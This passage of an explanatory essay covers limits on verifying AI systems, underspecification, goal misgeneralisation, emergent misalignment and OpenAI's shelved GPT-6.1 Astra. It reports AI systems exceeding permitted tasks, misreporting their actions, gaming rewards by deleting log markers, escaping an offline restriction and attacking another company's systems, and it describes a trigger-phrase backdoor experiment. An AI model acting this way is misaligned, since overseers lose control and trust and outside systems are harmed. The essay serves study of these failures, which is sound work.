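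They consider around 2^80 states manageable, rather than 2^1,000,000. At a billion checks a second, going through 2^80 states one by one would take about 38 million years, so even this would need an enormous number of computers or a better method.

Knowing that a program always stops isn't enough to determine how it behaves on inputs of every length. A program that takes one even number above 2 and checks whether it is the sum of two primes always stops, but nobody knows whether it would ever answer "no". *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports a related limit on testing. For controllers that work on an unlimited grid, no algorithm can take any two and compute an input length up to which testing would be enough to show that they agree on all inputs. The researchers therefore extracted individual controllers from their trained networks and verified those.

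*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can change itself. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that, although an algorithm can check whether a logical statement holds in one finite structure, no algorithm can list exactly the statements that hold in every finite structure. The paper adds that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether the system will still be safe after its next change.

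This is a serious objection for a system that can acquire more and more memory, but a weaker one for a system on fixed hardware. If the system rewrites its program, the new program is stored in the same memory, so the number of possible states stays finite. As before, the theorem about self-modification covers all systems at once. A developer could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks, among the methods that give something up in return for safety. The system would have to forgo every improvement that it couldn't prove safe, which at present would exclude most changes to a large network. Developers would lose a lot of usefulness, but they could still choose to do so for safety under the theorem.

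### Real numbers on digital computers

A separate group of theorems concerns the fact that digital computers can't store most real numbers exactly. A program has to work with approximations, which it can request to any finite number of digits.

Suppose a program must decide whether a temperature is above 20 degrees, and the true value is exactly 20. It reads 20.0, then 20.00, then 20.000. It can never safely answer "no", because a later digit might show that the temperature is slightly higher. So no algorithm can give the right answer for every real number, however powerful the computer is.

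Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, extend this kind of result to neural networks and distinguish two failures. In a Type 1 failure, no algorithm can solve the problem with a guarantee of correctness. This is typical of classification with real-valued inputs, as in the temperature example. In a Type 2 failure, a correct solution exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from data. They prove that no learning algorithm can exactly recover every real-valued network from examples of its inputs and outputs, and that no algorithm can always warn when an approximate solution to a Type 1 problem will fail.

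These results are about exact answers to problems stated in real numbers. If the learned network only has to be close to the original, the Type 2 failure can disappear. Both failures also disappear when the problem is quantized, meaning it uses only a discrete set of values. If every temperature has exactly two decimal places, a program can simply compare it with 20.00. Deployed networks work with a finite set of numbers, so these theorems don't rule out verifying those networks.

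The same difficulty arises when a physical quantity is converted to a digital one. Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can perform this quantization correctly in every case. If a sensor rounds to two decimal places, a temperature of exactly 20.005 degrees lies on the border between 20.00 and 20.01, and the program can't tell from finitely many digits which side it is on. In practice, engineers can often avoid the problem by allowing a margin. For example, a proof that a heater behaves safely for every reading between 20.00 and 20.01 covers both possibilities.

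In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, the same team (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) warns that digital hardware may be unable to meet legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation in some settings. They add that their notion of trustworthiness is strict, since it demands verifiably correct results, and that describing the task differently can avoid the impossibility. For example, a regulator could ask a carmaker to prove that its braking system works whenever the sensor error is below 1%, and these theorems don't rule out such a proof.

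## When trained behaviour departs from what designers intended

Impossibility theorems concern what no algorithm can do for every system, but most unintended behaviour occurs simply because several different behaviours fit the training examples equally well and training produces one that the designers did not want. The network still does exactly what its weights determine and stays within its architectural limits, but it crosses a limit that the designers intended.

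### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose health officials want to forecast an epidemic from its first few weeks. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others a day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 whether β is 0.3 and D is 10 or β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population has the disease in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

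D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this model to introduce a problem they also found in neural networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such a procedure does not favour a network that will also work on other kinds of data.

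In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks to classify photographs from ImageNet. The networks had the same architecture (ResNet-50), data and settings, and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The table shows how they did on ordinary test photographs and on harder ones. The standard deviation measures how far a typical network was from the average.

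| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the differences between their scores were more than 20 times larger on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on the altered photographs, so a developer who chose the network with the best ordinary score would have learned little about how it handled pixelation.

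The seed explains only the differences between the networks. Most of the drop from 75.9% to 19.7% was common to all 50, which suggests a weakness in the architecture or the data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where every network learns the same fault from the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious patches of skin, and a network trained on photographs of these patches may rely on the marks. Retraining with a new seed would probably reproduce that fault. When a procedure is underspecified, retraining may replace one fault with another, so developers have to test each finished network rather than rely on tests of an earlier copy.

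Language models had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT that rated how similar two sentences were, and all of them did about equally well on the standard test. The team then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The correlation between the ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. A designer who wanted a model without gender stereotypes could not have told these versions apart by their test scores.

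### The coin at the end of the level

Underspecification can also affect what an agent appears to aim at. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching it. The team trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

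Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its behaviour there fits a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

Let R be the reward for reaching the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. R and R′ are equal on every training level, so an agent that maximises one also maximises the other, and the reward can't steer training towards one rather than the other. They differ only on the test levels. The word "goal" here describes behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their definition doesn't require a network to contain a representation of a goal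 or a desire to pursue it.

Counting coins alone can understate the failure, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and compared the trained agent with a crude program that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down. They also tested their own remedy, ACE.

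| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program | 55.5% |
| Trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE without human help | 65.4% |
| ACE after a person chose the right goal | 71.7% |

The trained agent's lead of 3.6 points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Shah and colleagues tested the coin's influence more directly by making it invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so the coin may have had a small influence on some agents.

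ACE uses unlabelled pictures from the new levels to generate two possible goals that fit the training rewards. A person can then pick the right one, and the agent trains further using its own estimate of that reward. A single choice between two pictures was enough for a large improvement, which shows how little information was missing. But ACE is a proprietary product of Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and this test covers only one game.

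Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and these hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Another part chooses the agent's actions, and these fitted "move right" better than "reach the wall". When the team made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases instead of stopping there.

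### What more varied training can fix

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. If an agent that runs to the right hits the coin by luck in 55% of those levels, it misses the coin in the other 45%, which is 0.9% of all levels. That is a small loss, but over millions of steps it consistently favours agents that go to the coin. In Shah and colleagues' version of the experiment, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

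Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

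*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes better use of rare levels by searching for those with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. For an agent that always runs to the right, regret is close to zero when the coin is at the end and high when the agent misses it elsewhere, so the search picks informative levels more often. In a maze similar to the one with the cheese, this worked when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals, whereas choosing levels at random failed. But the designers still have to supply some informative levels to start with.

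Sometimes the designers have not decided which goal they mean. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze where the reward was a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was right or wrong, because nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's study of more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze, traces such preferences to agents detecting the object through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

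### Correct feedback and flawed objectives

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The table illustrates both with CoinRun, but the specification gaming example is invented.

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Leaves out something the designers wanted | Rewards the right result |
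| Example | Coins reappear after the player touches them, so the agent touches the same one for ever | The coin has moved, and the agent runs past it |
| Score on the stated objective | High | Low |
| Usual remedy | Change the objective | Vary the training situations |

The agent described earlier, which got a perfect score by deleting the markers in its own logs, was gaming its specification. In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported the same problem in an automated alignment research system, which "reward-hacks in ways we did not anticipate". Both systems scored well, so their scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

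Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when all the feedback is correct. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores each flight by adding up weights for cost, stops and flying at night. The user's real preferences correspond to weights of −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight, but the assistant has learned weights of 1, −5 and 2. The first three rows below show a past choice, and the last two show a new one.

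| Flight | Score with the user's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, no stops, night (the user chose this) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Cost 4, no stops, day | −4 | 4 |
| Cost 9, no stops, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight the user chose. In the new choice, the user would want the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight.

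A prompt can produce the same kind of gap between intended and actual behaviour without any change to the weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each example had exactly two unknown letters, and the model was supposed to query the user for their values. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before answering.

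The boundary between the two failures depends on what the specification includes. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the designers also chose the training levels, and nothing in them indicated that the coin mattered more than the wall. If the specification includes those levels, CoinRun's specification was flawed too. This makes it easier to blame the designers for the failure, but it would still be just as hard for them to notice beforehand, because they expected a good score.

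### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some recommended harmful actions, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A version of the study in *Nature* (2026) reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

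The controls help to show which part of the training had this effect:

| Training examples | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, with no mention of the flaw | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Flawed code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
| Flawed code only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise | Almost only when the trigger is present |

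Fine-tuning on code was therefore not enough to cause the change, even when the code was flawed. It also mattered that the assistant supplied the flaws to someone who had not asked for them. The trigger experiment is the most worrying for testers, because a developer who did not know the trigger phrase would probably have seen only normal answers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the main comparison with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. It tested three versions of each model, one fine-tuned on insecure code, one fine-tuned on secure code and one without the new fine-tuning. In the Qwen models, the fine-tuning adjusted only a relatively small set of added weights. Each version answered Betley and colleagues' eight questions 30 times. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models. But the replication used the original questions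 and GPT-4o scored the answers, so any bias in either would affect these results too.

Later work has begun to explain why the effect spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared a model's activations, the numbers its neurons output, before and after narrow fine-tuning (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). The fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions, which suggests that narrow training changes something the network also uses for other tasks. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found patterns of activity linked to misaligned characters in text, including a "toxic persona" pattern that strongly influenced how misaligned the model's answers were.

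The effect is broad but uneven. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answer to a question would be from the original model's activations while it read that question. They also tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well without the wider misalignment. So, at least for that task, the misalignment doesn't seem to have been an accident of one training run, unlike the differences between D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks.

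### Correcting the behaviour

Further training can often undo such damage. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in their models with only a few hundred harmless examples. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems could find corrections themselves. The systems repeatedly proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, and measured the results on several safety benchmarks. The aim was to improve the safety scores while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

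The best methods significantly reduced all ten. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, these methods also did well on benchmarks withheld from the automated researchers and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models more than four times larger than those used to develop them.

For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started with a score of 60 out of 100, the automated researchers would raise it to 94 and the human researchers to 68. The automated figure came from repeated testing, so some of the advantage may come from the number of attempts rather than better ideas. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an automated system to reduce sycophancy, political bias and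 one type of jailbreak.

These results are good evidence that unintended behaviour produced by training need not be permanent, but weaker evidence that developers can correct failures nobody has measured. The automated researchers needed a benchmark that revealed the problem, and CoinRun shows how a system can score very well on every available test and still have a flaw that a different test would expose. The withheld benchmarks help with this, but they measure failures that people had already thought of.

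*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that AI systems under pressure to produce convincing results will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be less reassuring than agreement among independent people. The paper argues about what could happen in automated research generally and doesn't identify an error in Chen and colleagues' results.

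### What agents may do and what they can do

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, but the software lets it change any file on the computer. If the agent deletes something in another folder, it crosses an intended limit without bypassing any technical barrier.

OpenAI found a problem of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and in some tests failed to report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when it was unsafe to do so. Neither article gives failure rates, so readers can't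 tell whether the failures were common, or rare but too serious for OpenAI to accept.

The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing demanding tasks without help but did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. A missing permission is one such obstacle. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks and doesn't penalise unauthorised steps, it can reward those steps too. That would be specification gaming, although OpenAI's public comments don't establish that it happened here. OpenAI gave no new release date when it confirmed its decision not to release the model, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI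 abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

Access limits can fail as well. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got past a flawed restriction meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations had attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation.

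Effective access limits can still prevent harm. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, where no real system was at risk. This kind of protection is harder to keep when people want an agent to do real work, because the agent needs access to real files and services.

### Cause and control

These cases support the view that designers' choices cause unintended behaviour. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the end of every level, and moving it in 2% of them changed what the agents did. Betley and colleagues could produce or prevent broad misalignment by changing the training examples. Anyone who now trains an agent in a setting where two goals always coincide can hardly call the result unforeseeable. On this reading, designers should be held responsible for the behaviour even if they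 did not want it, and blaming the network would distract from their decisions.

On a second reading, the designers caused the behaviour but did not control it. Before D'Amour and colleagues tested their networks on pixelated photographs, they had no basis for preferring one seed to another. The designers of a coding assistant might have no reason to ask it about ruling the world. To control such an outcome, designers would need to know which choice mattered, what it would lead to and how to get a different result without losing something else they wanted.

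The two readings are compatible unless one thinks, as Matthias does, that people can't be responsible for what they could not predict. The first is most convincing for failures that researchers have already described, because developers can look for them, and the second for failures that are new or hard to fix without drawbacks, such as when a model becomes less persistent as it becomes more careful about permission.

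OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits both. Training had not produced the behaviour the company wanted, but the company could still test the model and keep it from the public. It controlled the release without fully controlling the model. Such control depends on tests that reveal the problem in time, and it can't prevent harm during training. The model that reached a public chatbot on 20 September did so long before anyone had to decide whether to release it.
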